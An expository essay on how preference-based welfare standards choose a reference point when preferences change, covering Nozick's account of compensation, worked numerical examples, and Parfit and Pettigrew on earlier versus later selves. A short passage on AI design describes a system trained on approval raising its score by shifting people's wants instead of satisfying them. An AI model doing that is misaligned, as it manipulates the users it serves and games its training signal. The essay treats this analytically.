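# Neutral reference points for preference standards when preferences change under influence

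## What preference standards measure and when they need a reference point

A preference standard is a rule for judging outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. Economists apply one when they ask whether a new road or tax leaves people better off in their own judgement, and some philosophers define a person's well-being as getting what she wants. The rule is harder to apply when the thing being judged also changes what people want. For example, someone may rank two lives one way before moving abroad and the opposite way afterwards. The standard then needs a reference point, meaning the preferences, time or counterfactual world used for the comparison. A reference point that is a state of the world, such as how things would have gone without the move, is called a baseline. Philosophers, economists and designers of AI systems that learn from human feedback all have to choose a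 reference point, and many of them would like one that favours neither the old preferences nor the new ones.

### Orderings, curves and numbers

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of options from better to worse by her own judgment. She may rank one option above another or rank them equally, which is called indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, most applications also assume that the ordering is complete and transitive. An ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of options, and transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.

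An indifference curve is a set of options that one preference ordering ranks as equally good. Suppose a woman likes six apples and two bananas exactly as much as three apples and four bananas. Both bundles lie on one of her curves, and bundles with more of both fruits lie on a higher one. If she always prefers more fruit to less, two curves from the same ordering never cross, but curves from different orderings can. If her taste shifts towards bananas, she will prefer the second bundle to the first, and the two will no longer lie on the same curve. Changing preferences therefore create a difficulty for the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of compensation, because it becomes unclear which curve a compensating payment should bring someone back to.

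Economists often attach numbers, called utilities, to an ordering. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Both sets imply the same choices when outcomes are certain. On a cardinal scale, the gaps between the numbers also have meaning, which matters when there is risk. With the first set, a coin toss between A and C is as attractive as getting B for sure (an average of 2 against 2), while with the second it is far better (50.5 against 2). The zero and unit of a cardinal scale are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the scale alone doesn't show whether one person's 10 is as much as another's, or as much as her own 10 twenty years later. Any standard that adds up or trades off utilities across selves must also assume a common scale.

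The Pareto criterion, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires only preference orderings. One outcome is better than another if at least one person ranks it higher and nobody ranks it lower. Most policies hurt somebody, and in those cases the criterion doesn't rank the outcomes. It also requires each person to have a single ordering. If a housing policy leads people who preferred the city to prefer the suburbs, the condition that nobody ranks the policy lower has no definite meaning until we specify which ordering to use for each resident.

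### Actual and idealised preferences

Actual preferences are the ones a person has, including those based on mistakes. Idealised preferences are the ones she would have after specified corrections, such as gaining full information and reasoning clearly. Theories of idealisation differ over which corrections to make and whose psychology to start from.

Welfare economics contains both approaches, and Fanciullo criticizes each in *On Sense and Preference*. On the standard view, people choose what they prefer and are better off whenever they get it, so economists can infer welfare from choices. The rival view looks for "latent" preferences, the ones a perfectly rational version of the person would act on. Fanciullo objects to both because someone may prefer, without any error, to suffer a harm in another person's place, and satisfying that preference does not make her better off. The latent view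 has a further problem because the perfectly rational version may have different interests, and the actual person might not care about getting what that version wants.

The word "prefer" has two senses. Fanciullo takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers wine in the sense that wine is what attracts her, but she prefers water once she takes her promise into account. Her choice reveals only the second preference, so a preference standard has to specify which sense it uses even before any preferences change.

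### Learning a fact and changing what one wants

Preference change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake. A commuter who switches from the bus to the train after reading a new timetable has not changed her preferences in this sense, because she still wants to get home early, as she did before. By contrast, Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, takes an example from Thomas Nagel in which a person favours an adventurous life over a quiet one in youth, then favours the quiet one in old age. She need not have learned anything new about adventure in between.

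News can also change preferences. Someone who loves sailing may lose all desire to sail after hearing that a friend has drowned, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. So when someone's ranking changes after she learns a fact, more than her beliefs may have changed. The test is whether the fact, together with something she already wanted, gives her a reason for the new ranking.

Acquired tastes are the hard case. A man finds black coffee unpleasant, drinks it every day for a month to keep a colleague company, and ends up preferring it to tea. Perhaps he learned what coffee is like once the bitterness stops distracting him, which he could not have learned by reading. Perhaps the month changed his palate, and beforehand he would have disliked coffee however well informed he was. An economist could add that he always wanted pleasure from drinks and has only become better at getting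 it from coffee. All three explanations fit his purchases, but they have different implications for a preference standard. If he learned something, his later preference is better informed, which is an obvious reason to give it priority. A change in his palate provides no such reason. Many real cases probably involve both, so a standard that depends on separating learning from changes in taste will give uncertain results.

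A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she did not has one, and so would the coffee drinker if he had set out to like coffee. Meta-preferences may not settle the choice between an earlier and a later preference ordering, because they can change too. A convert to a strict religion is usually glad she converted, even if she disliked the idea beforehand.

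### One person with two orderings

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives two clear examples of the difficulty. In the first, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In the second, an unmarried man is deciding whether to marry, and will come to prefer whichever life he rejects. If he marries, he will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage that his own fails to meet, and he will wish he were single. If he stays single, his ideas will remain less demanding and he will wish he were married. The first pattern can be called self-confirming and the second self-defeating, though these labels are not Bykvist's.

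| Pattern | Ordering after living with A | Ordering after living with B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming (A: Oxford, B: Sweden) | A above B | B above A |
| Self-defeating (A: marry, B: stay single) | B above A | A above B |

Under a standard based on the preferences the person has afterwards, every choice in the first row is acceptable and every choice in the second is unacceptable, so the standard doesn't determine which life is better in either row.

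The person making the decision also has a current ordering, which may match either column or neither. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who wrote a book on such choices after long deliberation over whether to adopt a child, gives an example in a Cardiff University blog post. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour parenthood. If remaining child-free would leave his values unchanged, his current ordering is one of the two in the self-confirming row, so judging by it means choosing one column over the other.

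Some reversals need no reference point, because the two orderings do not conflict. Bykvist notes that a man may favour being married only on condition that he would still favour it once married. If he learns that he would not, he loses the wish. Personal ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in later life wants it even for a future in which she has stopped caring about honesty. Moreno makes a related point about tastes. A young woman who loves grapes, but knows that she will come to dislike them, probably does not care whether her older self gets any. The younger and older selves conflict only if one has a wish about what happens to the other.

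Even when the two orderings agree, a problem can remain. Bykvist assigns numbers to how a person would regard each of two lives while leading one of them. Positive numbers mean she favours a life, negative numbers mean she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. In one of his cases, she would regard the first and second lives as 0 and −2 while leading the first, and as 8 and 6 while leading the second. She ranks the first life higher either way, so it ought to be better for her. Yet she would favour the second life while leading it and feel neutral about the first while leading that one, so only the second seems good for her. Bykvist concludes that what counts is how she feels about the life she is leading, and he gives up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better. The contradiction depends on a meaningful zero, which an ordering lacks, so a standard built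 on orderings alone avoids it. But such a standard can show only that one life ranks above another, not that either is good.

### What "neutral" asks for

The demand for a neutral standard includes at least four separate demands. The definitions given here are working definitions, and a critic could reasonably divide the demands differently.

Content neutrality means that the standard does not favour preferences because of what they are for. Discounting a taste for gambling because gambling is worthless violates content neutrality, but discounting it because a casino implanted it does not, at least on its face, since that objection is to the taste's origin. Giving up content neutrality would not remove the problem of changing preferences. Bykvist points out that a theory that ranks lives by their objective worth and uses preferences to break ties faces the same problem whenever two lives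 are equally worthy.

A preference standard is independent of influence if the process being evaluated cannot change the verdict by changing the preferences used to reach it. A standard fails this test if it credits a casino for satisfying a taste for gambling that the casino created. The test still allows people's preferences to change. A school can change what its pupils want and still be judged by a standard it cannot influence.

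Symmetry between selves gives a person's earlier and later preferences equal authority, but it does not determine how to combine them. In Moreno's numerical version of Nagel's example, the young self gives +10 to her adventurous youth and −5 to her quiet old age, and the old self gives them −3 and +7. Adding up each self's attitudes yields 5 for youth and 4 for old age. Adding up both selves' attitudes towards each period yields 7 and 2. Counting only each self's attitude towards her own period yields 10 and 7. All three methods treat the selves alike, though comparing the results assumes a common scale. Bykvist favours the last method. Moreno defends the other two as answers to different questions, the first about how well off the person is during a period and the second about how good that period is for her.

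The remaining demand is that the standard give an answer in every case. Completeness is a similar demand on one person's ordering, but meeting it is not enough. Both orderings in each row of the table are complete, yet a rule that requires them to agree gives no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in preferences that could close in only one way, for instance through further reflection, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that cannot close at all. Requiring an answer is harmless for the first kind of gap. For the other two, the answer has to come from something other than the person's preferences.

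When preferences are fixed, two of these demands hold automatically. There is only one ordering, so no process can tamper with it and there is no second self to neglect. That may be why the whole set looks like common sense, even though no standard can meet all four demands in some cases of preference change.

Liberals favour content neutrality because reasonable people disagree. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, supposes that questions of justice in a pluralistic society call for a public standard of welfare. As far as is reasonable, each person should be able to recognise in that standard the things she wants for herself, weighted by the importance she gives them, and the standard should be sensitive to the differing views of reasonable people. The other demands also appeal to liberals. A government would face little restraint if it could pass its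 own test by re-educating its citizens. If it always sided with a citizen's later self, it would in effect be choosing who she should become.

Fanciullo suspects that the only motive for the received view may be that it makes preference and welfare measurable through choices. An economist who measures welfare this way does not have to judge what people buy, and can compare any two policies for which the data exist. But the measure should be independent of what it measures. Otherwise, an advertising campaign that makes people want a product would count as an improvement in the product.

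Designers of AI systems face these demands in practice. A company whose product serves millions of people with different outlooks has good reason not to write its own tastes into the objective, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. But training needs a score for every output the system produces, so the company can't really leave the difficult cases undecided. And if the objective is people's approval, a system can score higher either by giving people what they want or by shifting their wants towards what is easy to provide. The designers can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

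## Nozick on compensation: which indifference curve counts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defends a minimal state, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud and does little else. He treats individual rights as a boundary around each person. In chapter 4 he considers whether others may cross that boundary without permission if they compensate the person inside. He therefore has to say how much compensation is enough, and he uses indifference curves to do so.

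### Full compensation

On Nozick's definition, a payment fully compensates someone for an act if the act and the payment together leave her no worse off than she would have been with neither. In economists' terms, the payment puts her on an indifference curve at least as high as the one she would otherwise have been on. Suppose a driver wrecks a woman's bicycle. Full compensation is whatever sum makes her, by her own ranking, as well off walking with the money as she would have been riding without it. Much of the definition's appeal is that nobody else has to decide what the bicycle is worth.

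The definition compares the victim's actual position with one that never came about. Nozick says that he is "shamelessly" ignoring the general problems with such comparisons, and he mentions some particular problems without solving them. If the victim's position was already getting worse, the baseline could be where she was or where she was heading. If a fire would have destroyed the bicycle the next day, perhaps the driver owes less. In a footnote, Nozick also asks whether the victim should be indifferent at the time of the original act or at the time of payment. He remarks that using the time of payment would encourage people to cross boundaries, since time heals wounds. He doesn't pursue this, but it is a good part of the difficulty with changing preferences, because the person who owes the victim money gains if she comes to mind her loss less after the act.

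Victims can often limit their losses, and Nozick tentatively holds that the wrongdoer should compensate only for the loss that a reasonably prudent victim would have suffered. Suppose a victim was at 100 on some utility scale before the act, would be at 80 if she had taken sensible steps, and is at 50 because she took none. The wrongdoer owes her 20, which brings her up to 70. As Nozick notes, this rule needs a scale on which the differences between numbers are meaningful. He doesn't discuss whether learning to like what is left counts as a sensible step. If a prudent person would have got used to walking, a woman who goes on missing her bicycle has to bear part of the loss herself.

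### What a seller would have accepted

Nozick objects to allowing every crossing that comes with full compensation, partly because the person who crosses would keep all the gains from trade. Suppose an orchard owner would sell a strip of land for $200 or more, and a builder would pay up to $500 for it. Any price in between benefits both. Full compensation is $200, so a builder who takes the land first and pays afterwards keeps the whole $300 gain. Nozick has no theory of the fair price, but he sees no reason why one side should get everything. He contrasts full compensation with market compensation, the price the two would have negotiated beforehand, which is usually higher. He thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

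Later in the chapter Nozick describes the two amounts again, this time assessing them at different dates. Full compensation is barely enough to make the victim say afterwards that she is glad the act happened, while market compensation is what would have secured her consent beforehand. He is discussing feared acts, where fear looks very different in hindsight and nobody can work out later what a frightened person would have accepted. But the difference in dates matters for any preference that changes. If the orchard owner loses interest in trees after the builder cuts hers down, market compensation depends on her old preferences and full compensation, on this description, depends on her new ones. The gap between the two amounts then reflects her change of taste as well as the division of gains.

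An owner's valuation can also depend on what other people will pay. A woman might sell her bicycle for $50 until she learns that three neighbours would each give her $120. After that, selling it for $50 would leave her on a lower indifference curve than keeping it. Her preferences, in the sense used here, are the same, since she wants money and transport as much as before and has only learned what the bicycle will fetch. But the payment that restores her curve has more than doubled because of what her neighbours want. Nozick says that some complicated set of counterfactuals might separate an owner's preferences from her knowledge of other people's demand, but that nobody has yet produced one.

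In a long footnote, Nozick finds a related problem in economists' usual explanation of trade, that two people exchange goods because each prefers what the other has. A baseball team may trade a player for one it likes less, planning to trade him to another team for someone it likes more. One could reply that the team does prefer the intermediate player, because it can trade him for the one it wants. This reply relies on the principle that anyone who knows she can exchange one good for another ranks the first at least as high as the second. But suppose Ann has an apple, Ben has a pear, and each prefers the other's fruit. Ann knows she can trade her apple for the pear, so by the principle she ranks the apple at least as high as the pear. She then no longer prefers Ben's fruit, and the explanation of their trade fails. Part of the trouble is that "prefer" covers both wanting a thing for its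 own sake and wanting it for what it will bring in exchange. An example about tastes is therefore cleaner if nobody can resell anything.

Nozick (1977), in *On Austrian methodology*, made a separate argument about indifference, unrelated to changing tastes, against economists of the Austrian school such as Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard. Rothbard held that every action shows a preference and none can show indifference. But Austrians also accept the law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. Nozick objected that two pounds of butter are units of the same good only if people are indifferent between them, so the law depends on the notion the Austrians rejected. Walter Block replied that a man's hundred pounds of butter are interchangeable until he gives one up, at which point that pound becomes a different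 good. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, in the Mises Institute's *Two Notes on Preference and Indifference*, finds this ad hoc, because butter is still butter after its owner decides to part with some. He says the man chooses to give up a pound of butter, but does not choose that it be the 72nd pound. If he is really indifferent, he will let somebody else pick which one. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, defends Hoppe and adds that Nozick was too strict in requiring everybody to be indifferent, since two units can be the same good for one person and different goods for another. Hoppe's reply seems better than Block's, but the dispute concerns people's preference orderings at a given time, so an Austrian who accepts indifference on Hoppe's terms still has to decide which ordering to use after a change of taste.

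### Fears that an environment could remove

Nozick also objects that permitting every compensated crossing would make people afraid. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it was a good bargain. If a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month and pay you $2,000", he will spend the month jumping at noises. The attacker could compensate his own victim for the fear, but nobody would compensate the frightened people who were never attacked. Nozick concludes that a society has reason to prohibit such acts, even when every victim would receive full compensation.

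This leaves the question of why anyone would fear a package he regards as good on the whole. Nozick suggests that people fear parts of a package, such as the pain, whatever they think of the whole. He wonders whether these fears depend on the society people grew up in. People raised among frequent, random assaults might learn to tolerate the risk as a background condition. If they could, he says, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit assault. In a footnote on risky activities, he asks whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of compensation, or even leave people to tranquillise themselves.

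Nozick doesn't answer this question, but a rule that prohibits whatever people fear is clearly not independent of influence. A government could comply with it by tolerating assaults until its citizens stopped fearing them, and the citizens' calm would then count in favour of the policy that had produced it. Of all the problems in the chapter, this comes closest to the problem of changing preferences, because the act being judged alters the attitudes by which people judge it.

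### An act that changes tastes

Nozick's definition of full compensation covers any act that crosses a boundary, including acts that change what the victim wants. He doesn't discuss such acts in these passages, so applying the definition to them is a reconstruction. He raised the problems of date and baseline as difficulties for compensation, not as a refutation of idealised preferences. A critic who wanted to use them as a refutation would have to show that the victim's earlier and later preference orderings still conflict under full information and clear reasoning.

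Suppose a woman has 10 quiet evenings at home (q) and 10 meals out (m) each month. She ranks combinations by 2q + m, so a quiet evening is worth two meals to her. A neighbour then breaks an agreement with her by opening a music club, and she loses 4 of the evenings. Months of noise and company also change her tastes, until she ranks combinations by q + 2m and a quiet evening is worth only half a meal to her. The neighbour can't return the evenings and offers her meal vouchers that she can't resell.

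By her old tastes, her original position scores 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 and her new one scores 2 × 6 + 10 = 22. She is 8 points short, and each meal adds 1 point, so the neighbour owes her 8 meals. By her new tastes, the original position scores 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 and the new one scores 6 + 2 × 10 = 26. She is 4 points short, and each meal adds 2 points, so the neighbour owes her only 2 meals.

We get a further answer if we ask, as Nozick does, where the victim was heading. Suppose that without the club she would still have become somewhat more sociable, and would by now rank combinations by q + m.

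| Tastes used for the comparison | Score with 10 evenings and 10 meals | Score with 6 evenings and 10 meals | Meals owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers before the act (2q + m) | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Those she would have now without the act (q + m) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Those she has now because of the act (q + 2m) | 30 | 26 | 2 |

Every row has the same baseline, the state of the world in which she still has all 10 evenings. The rows differ only in the preference ordering used to rank that baseline against her present life. Nozick defines full compensation as leaving the victim as well off as she would otherwise have been, which identifies the two lives to compare. He does not say which tastes to use in comparing them, and he would not need to if tastes were constant.

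If we compare her satisfaction before the act, measured by her old tastes, with her satisfaction now, measured by her new ones, the debt depends on the units we choose, which the orderings don't fix. She scored 30 then and scores 26 now, so 2 meals would bring her back to 30. But the formula 2q + 4m ranks every combination exactly as q + 2m does, and it gives her present life a score of 52. On this scale she seems to have gained from the act, and the neighbour owes her nothing. If we halve q + 2m instead, her present life scores 13 and he owes 17 meals. In general, multiplying q + 2m by a positive number k gives a debt of 15/k − 13 meals, or zero if that is negative, so a suitable k will produce any debt. This can't happen within one ordering, because doubling the old scale doubles both the shortfall and the value of each meal, and the debt stays at 8.

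The tentative rule about prudent victims does no better, because its scale measures gaps within one preference ordering but shares no unit with the scale for another. Statisticians who measure the cost of living face a similar choice. Martin (2021) explains in *Revisiting Taste Change in Cost-of-Living Measurement* that a consumer price index usually evaluates price changes by one given set of preferences. Some other indexes are also meant to capture how the change in tastes affects people's welfare, but they need a stronger assumption about preferences, which data on prices and purchases don't establish.

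Someone could instead have the neighbour compensate her with 8 meals, because this leaves her no worse off by any of the three orderings. That is a sensible way to treat a wrongdoer, but it adds to the definition a rule that all the orderings must agree, and for some pairs of tastes no compensation would satisfy that rule. If the noise had left her caring only about quiet, no number of vouchers would be enough.

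The example also shows that the definition captures little of what has happened to her. Suppose the club had changed her tastes but left her evenings and meals as they were. Each ordering would then rank her position as equal to the baseline, and the neighbour would owe her nothing. She might still be angry that he had altered her tastes without asking. To count the change in her tastes as a loss, we would have to include tastes among the things she ranks, and then decide whether to use her ranking from before or after the change.

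### Fixing the date of judgment

The obvious fix is to judge by her tastes at the time of the act, and Nozick's remark about healing wounds gives a reason for it. The neighbour then owes 8 meals and can't reduce the debt by delaying payment or influencing her tastes before paying. She ends up with 6 evenings and 18 meals, which score 42 by her new tastes, compared with 30 for the life she lost. She has received far more than she now thinks the evenings were worth, but few people will object, because the neighbour was in the wrong.

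The rule looks worse when the change runs the other way. People sometimes discover how much they care about something only after losing it. Suppose she began with q + 2m and the noise made her crave quiet, so that she now ranks by 2q + m. Judging at the time of the act gives her 2 meals, but she now needs 8 to feel compensated. The early date benefits the neighbour even though the loss has come to matter more to her. It also gives her earlier preferences priority over her later ones, and whether earlier preferences deserve priority in general is a question that goes beyond compensation.

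The neighbour could also easily get around the date by putting on free concerts and dinners in the street for a year before opening the club. If her tastes had already become q + 2m by opening night, he would owe 2 meals even if compensation were judged by her tastes at the time of the act. A court could treat the concerts as part of the act and move the date back to before the first one. But it would need a reason to do so, and on most views changing someone's tastes by giving free concerts doesn't violate her rights.

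### Requiring consent in advance

If the neighbour has to ask first, she will refuse anything below 8 meals, and she may get more by bargaining. Requiring consent therefore gets her market compensation, and nobody has to reconstruct her attitudes afterwards. Nozick argues that consent can't be a universal requirement. The victims of an accident can't agree to it beforehand. Sometimes nobody knows who the victim will be, and sometimes the victim is known but can't be asked, for example because he is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. Nozick thinks there is a case for allowing an act with compensation afterwards if negotiation is impossible or very costly and the act doesn't cause fear, though he admits that he has no precise principle for when to allow it. When consent is unavailable, somebody has to choose a preference ordering and use it to calculate the payment.

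Even a negotiated agreement leaves part of the problem in place, because the woman signs it with her old tastes and lives with the result after they have changed. Nozick can accept this. He holds the non-paternalistic view that a person may permit others to do anything to her unless she has obligations to a third party. On that view, her consent makes the club permissible even if it leaves her on a lower indifference curve. But her consent shows only that her earlier ordering ranked the bargain above refusing it, which does not settle whether the club was good for her. And if neither party realised that the noise would change her tastes, she may not have consented to that change.

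The year of free concerts works here too. Once her tastes are q + 2m, she will willingly sell 4 evenings for as little as 2 meals, knowing what she is giving up. Anyone who thinks the neighbour has taken advantage of her must object to how he changed her tastes, since there is nothing wrong with the sale itself.

### Moving to a moral baseline

In his 1969 article "Coercion", Nozick tried to separate threats from offers using a baseline that depends partly on what people ought to do. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does, so both need a situation to compare with. Nozick considered the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. These usually coincide, but they differ in his best-known example. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning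 says that tomorrow he will refrain if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating him at all. Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers, and since the slave prefers not to be beaten, the proposal is a threat.

Under a moral baseline, the neighbour had no right to take the evenings, even if noisy clubs are normal in that part of town. But this baseline identifies a state of the world, with 10 evenings and 10 meals, that every row of the table already uses. So the neighbour still owes 8, 4 or 2 meals, depending on the ordering.

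Nozick's way of choosing between baselines has the same weakness, because it depends on the recipient's preference. An ethics course handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes another of his cases, in which a drug supplier will now hand over the drugs only if his customer beats somebody up. Nozick treats this as a threat to withhold the drugs, but would treat the same proposal from a stranger as an offer. Suppose the customer is an addict who prefers the normal course, in which he gets his drugs, to a morally better one in which nobody supplies them. If the supplier created the addiction, he also created the preference that determines the baseline. According to Kiener, Daniel Lyons criticised Nozick for giving the recipient's preference this role, and the addict's case suggests that Lyons was right to worry.

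Harry Frankfurt compares a proposal with what would have happened had the proposer never intervened, a baseline that depends on neither morality nor habit. The next handout in the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), reports that he thought the normal course of events too unstable to serve as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. If we imagine the neighbour absent, much as some designers of AI systems imagine the system absent, we learn what the woman would have had and what her tastes would have been, but not whether to use those tastes for the ranking.

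A moral baseline could do more if it included a right not to have one's tastes altered by wrongful means. The neighbour would then have wronged her twice, and a court could disregard her new tastes because of how she acquired them. The court would still have to choose between her tastes at the time of the act and the ones she would have developed anyway, so the neighbour would owe her 8 meals or 4. This is probably the strongest version of the reply, and it remains neutral about the content of her preferences, since it applies equally whether the noise led her to like restaurants or opera. But it requires a theory of which influences are wrongful, which can't be derived from her preferences.

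Zimmerman remarks in *Coercive Wage Offers* that some defenders of a moral account will object to Nozick's setting the baseline by prior rights alone and will want to include the maximisation of utility. If they are right, setting the baseline raises the same difficulty, because we would have to know whose tastes measure utility before we could say what morality required of the neighbour.

### Kamm on what would have happened anyway

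In *Baselines and Compensation*, Frances Kamm (2003) doubts that compensation should depend so heavily on what would have happened otherwise. She considers a driver who breaks a man's leg and so keeps him off a plane that crashes. The man is worse off than he was before the accident, but better off than if the driver had missed him, because he would have died. Kamm thinks the right comparison depends on why the driver hit him. If the driver was trying to keep him off the plane, the coming crash helps to explain the injury, and comparison with death is appropriate. If the driver was just careless, the crash had nothing to do with the injury, and the driver owes damages for the leg. Kamm calls this the cause dependence principle, and adds that the response to the coming disaster must be appropriate. A driver who knows about the disaster and is so jittery that he drives badly and kills the man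 is as liable as any other negligent driver.

Kamm's cases involve injuries rather than tastes, but the principle bears on the middle row of the table. The woman would have grown more sociable anyway, and that drift played no part in the neighbour's decision to open a club. By analogy with the careless driver, the neighbour can't use the drift to reduce what he owes her from 8 meals to 4.

Kamm also discusses victims who end up happier. Suppose a man must miss his plane to have the career that would make him happy, and a driver who knows this runs into him without asking, costing him his leg. Kamm thinks the driver would have a defence if this had saved the man's life, but not if it only made him happier. On this view, the neighbour can't justify offering 2 meals by pointing out that the victim is now content. But Kamm reaches this view by limiting the role of preferences. She lets a man's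 preferences settle choices among his own interests, so a doctor may treat his damaged little finger before his leg if his career depends on the finger. When his claims compete with someone else's, she prefers a more objective ranking of injuries. She also gives more weight to his devotion to a career in music than to a bare wish to have no leg, which breaks with content neutrality. On her approach, the number of meals due for a quiet evening might therefore depend on neither the old tastes nor the new ones.

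Promises show an advantage of basing the standard on entitlement rather than attitudes. If a man promises to deliver groceries to a woman who doesn't trust him, she may reasonably expect nothing. Kamm holds that she still has a right to the delivery, and that any comparison with the kept promise should use what she has a right to, regardless of what she expected. On this view, he can't reduce what he owes by teaching her to expect less. Kamm does limit his liability, excluding consequences that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as the loss of a fortune the woman would have made from a promised car. Kamm also doubts that the kept promise is the right baseline, because the promise gave the woman a right to his performance but not yet to the thing promised.

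If the law starts from the victim's condition before the injury, it can sometimes restore that condition directly. Suppose the neighbour could close the club and give back the 4 evenings. The woman would again have 10 evenings and 10 meals, which is equal to the baseline in every row of the table. No one would need an exchange rate between evenings and meals, so no one would have to choose between her old and new tastes. With her new tastes she would rather have 3 extra meals than the 4 evenings, but she couldn't complain that returning the evenings had left her worse off than before the injury. The neighbour can't give back evenings she has already lost, and has to compensate her for those with something else. Full compensation would then be 8 meals by her old tastes and 2 meals by her new ones.

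## Judging by earlier preferences, later preferences or both

In the club case, a court can use whichever tastes cost the neighbour more, because he was in the wrong. But most changes in what people want don't involve a wrongdoer. When someone's values shift with age, or with a job she took freely, we need other grounds for choosing between her earlier and later preferences to judge which life is better for her. There are four main rules. We can let the earlier preferences decide, let the later ones decide, call an option better only if both rank it higher, or weigh one set against the other.

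### Three jobs and two orderings

Every one of these rules has a serious drawback. A short proof shows why, using the example of a man who loves risk at 25 and will love security at 45, whichever job he takes. Job A is guiding mountain expeditions, job A+ is the same job with slightly better pay, and job B is a desk job with a good pension. From best to worst, he ranks the jobs A+, A, B at 25 and B, A+, A at 45.

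Suppose we want a rule that turns any two orderings into a single ranking and meets these demands:

- It ranks every pair of options, with ties allowed, and its ranking is transitive. Two options that both tie with a third therefore tie with each other.
- If both orderings prefer one option to another, the rule ranks that option higher.
- Its verdict on two options depends only on how each ordering ranks those two (pairwise independence).
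- Exchanging the earlier and later orderings never changes the verdict (symmetry between selves).
- Exchanging two options in both orderings exchanges them in the verdict. This is a form of content neutrality, because it stops the rule from favouring an option for what it is.

The younger man prefers A to B, and the older man prefers B to A. Suppose the rule ranks A above B. If we exchange the two selves, so that the younger man prefers B and the older man prefers A, symmetry between selves requires the rule to still rank A above B. But exchanging the two jobs instead gives the same pair of preferences, and then the rule has to rank B above A. It can't do both, so it can't rank A above B. By the same reasoning it can't rank B above A, and since it has to rank every pair, A and B tie.

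The argument didn't depend on the pay, so A+ and B tie as well. By transitivity, A then ties with A+. But the man prefers A+ to A at both ages, so the rule has to rank A+ higher, and the demands contradict one another.

We could give up transitivity and accept that A+ beats A while both tie with B. But someone willing to switch between tied options could go from A+ to B and then from B to A, losing the extra pay for nothing. Ignoring a preference he has at both ages looks even worse. The four rules give up something else.

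| Rule | Verdict on the three jobs | Demand given up |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences decide | A+ over A over B | Symmetry between selves |
| Later preferences decide | B over A+ over A | Symmetry between selves |
| Both must agree | A+ over A, B unranked against either | Completeness |
| Weigh them, with 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place | A+ (5) over B (4) over A (3) | Pairwise independence |

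Favouring one self slightly would not avoid the problem. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voters to a person's selves. The theorem covers methods that turn every combination of voters' orderings of three or more options into a complete and transitive ranking. If such a method respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options using only the voters' rankings of that pair, one voter's strict preferences always prevail. So a rule that gives the younger man 60 per cent of the say has to use more information than how each self ranks each pair.

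### Letting the earlier preferences decide

The best argument for the earlier preferences is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotion. The man thinks a life spent pursuing security and status is a waste, so his preference is a value judgment and not a mere taste, like a liking for lemon sorbet. Parfit argues that he can't coherently give the values he accepts now the same weight as values he expects to hold later but believes to be worthless. If he expected to grow wiser, and could predict what he would then think, he would in effect have changed his mind already. If he expected his judgment to decay, as happens to poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works, he would have reason to keep to his present view.

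A sceptic could ask why the young man trusts his present values when his older self will be just as confident. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but he thinks it gives no reason to grant special authority to the values the man will hold at 45. If the man should give weight to his later values because they are as likely to be right, he should give the same weight to the values of every other person who is as likely to be right.

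The rule works well in one of Pettigrew's cases. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she will prefer having had it to having had any other. Judging by her earlier preferences gives the sensible answer, which is to wait. Her later gladness is no evidence against waiting, since she would have been glad of the other child too.

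But Parfit's argument supports whichever values a person has when he makes a decision. By that argument, a man should act on his earlier values at 25 and on his later ones at 45. It gives no reason to judge his whole life in retrospect by what he thought at 25.

Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, without deciding that poetry mattered any less. If earlier preferences had authority because they came first, he would have a strong reason to write poems he no longer wants to write. Few people will believe he has such a reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the case of the reluctant poet into a problem for AI systems.

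In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's argument that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. He also considers whether that view would mean that it doesn't matter what happens to our desires after we die, and concludes that Parfit isn't committed to this. The two cases differ because a woman who dies wanting Venice to survive has not stopped caring about Venice in the way that Parfit stopped caring about being a poet.

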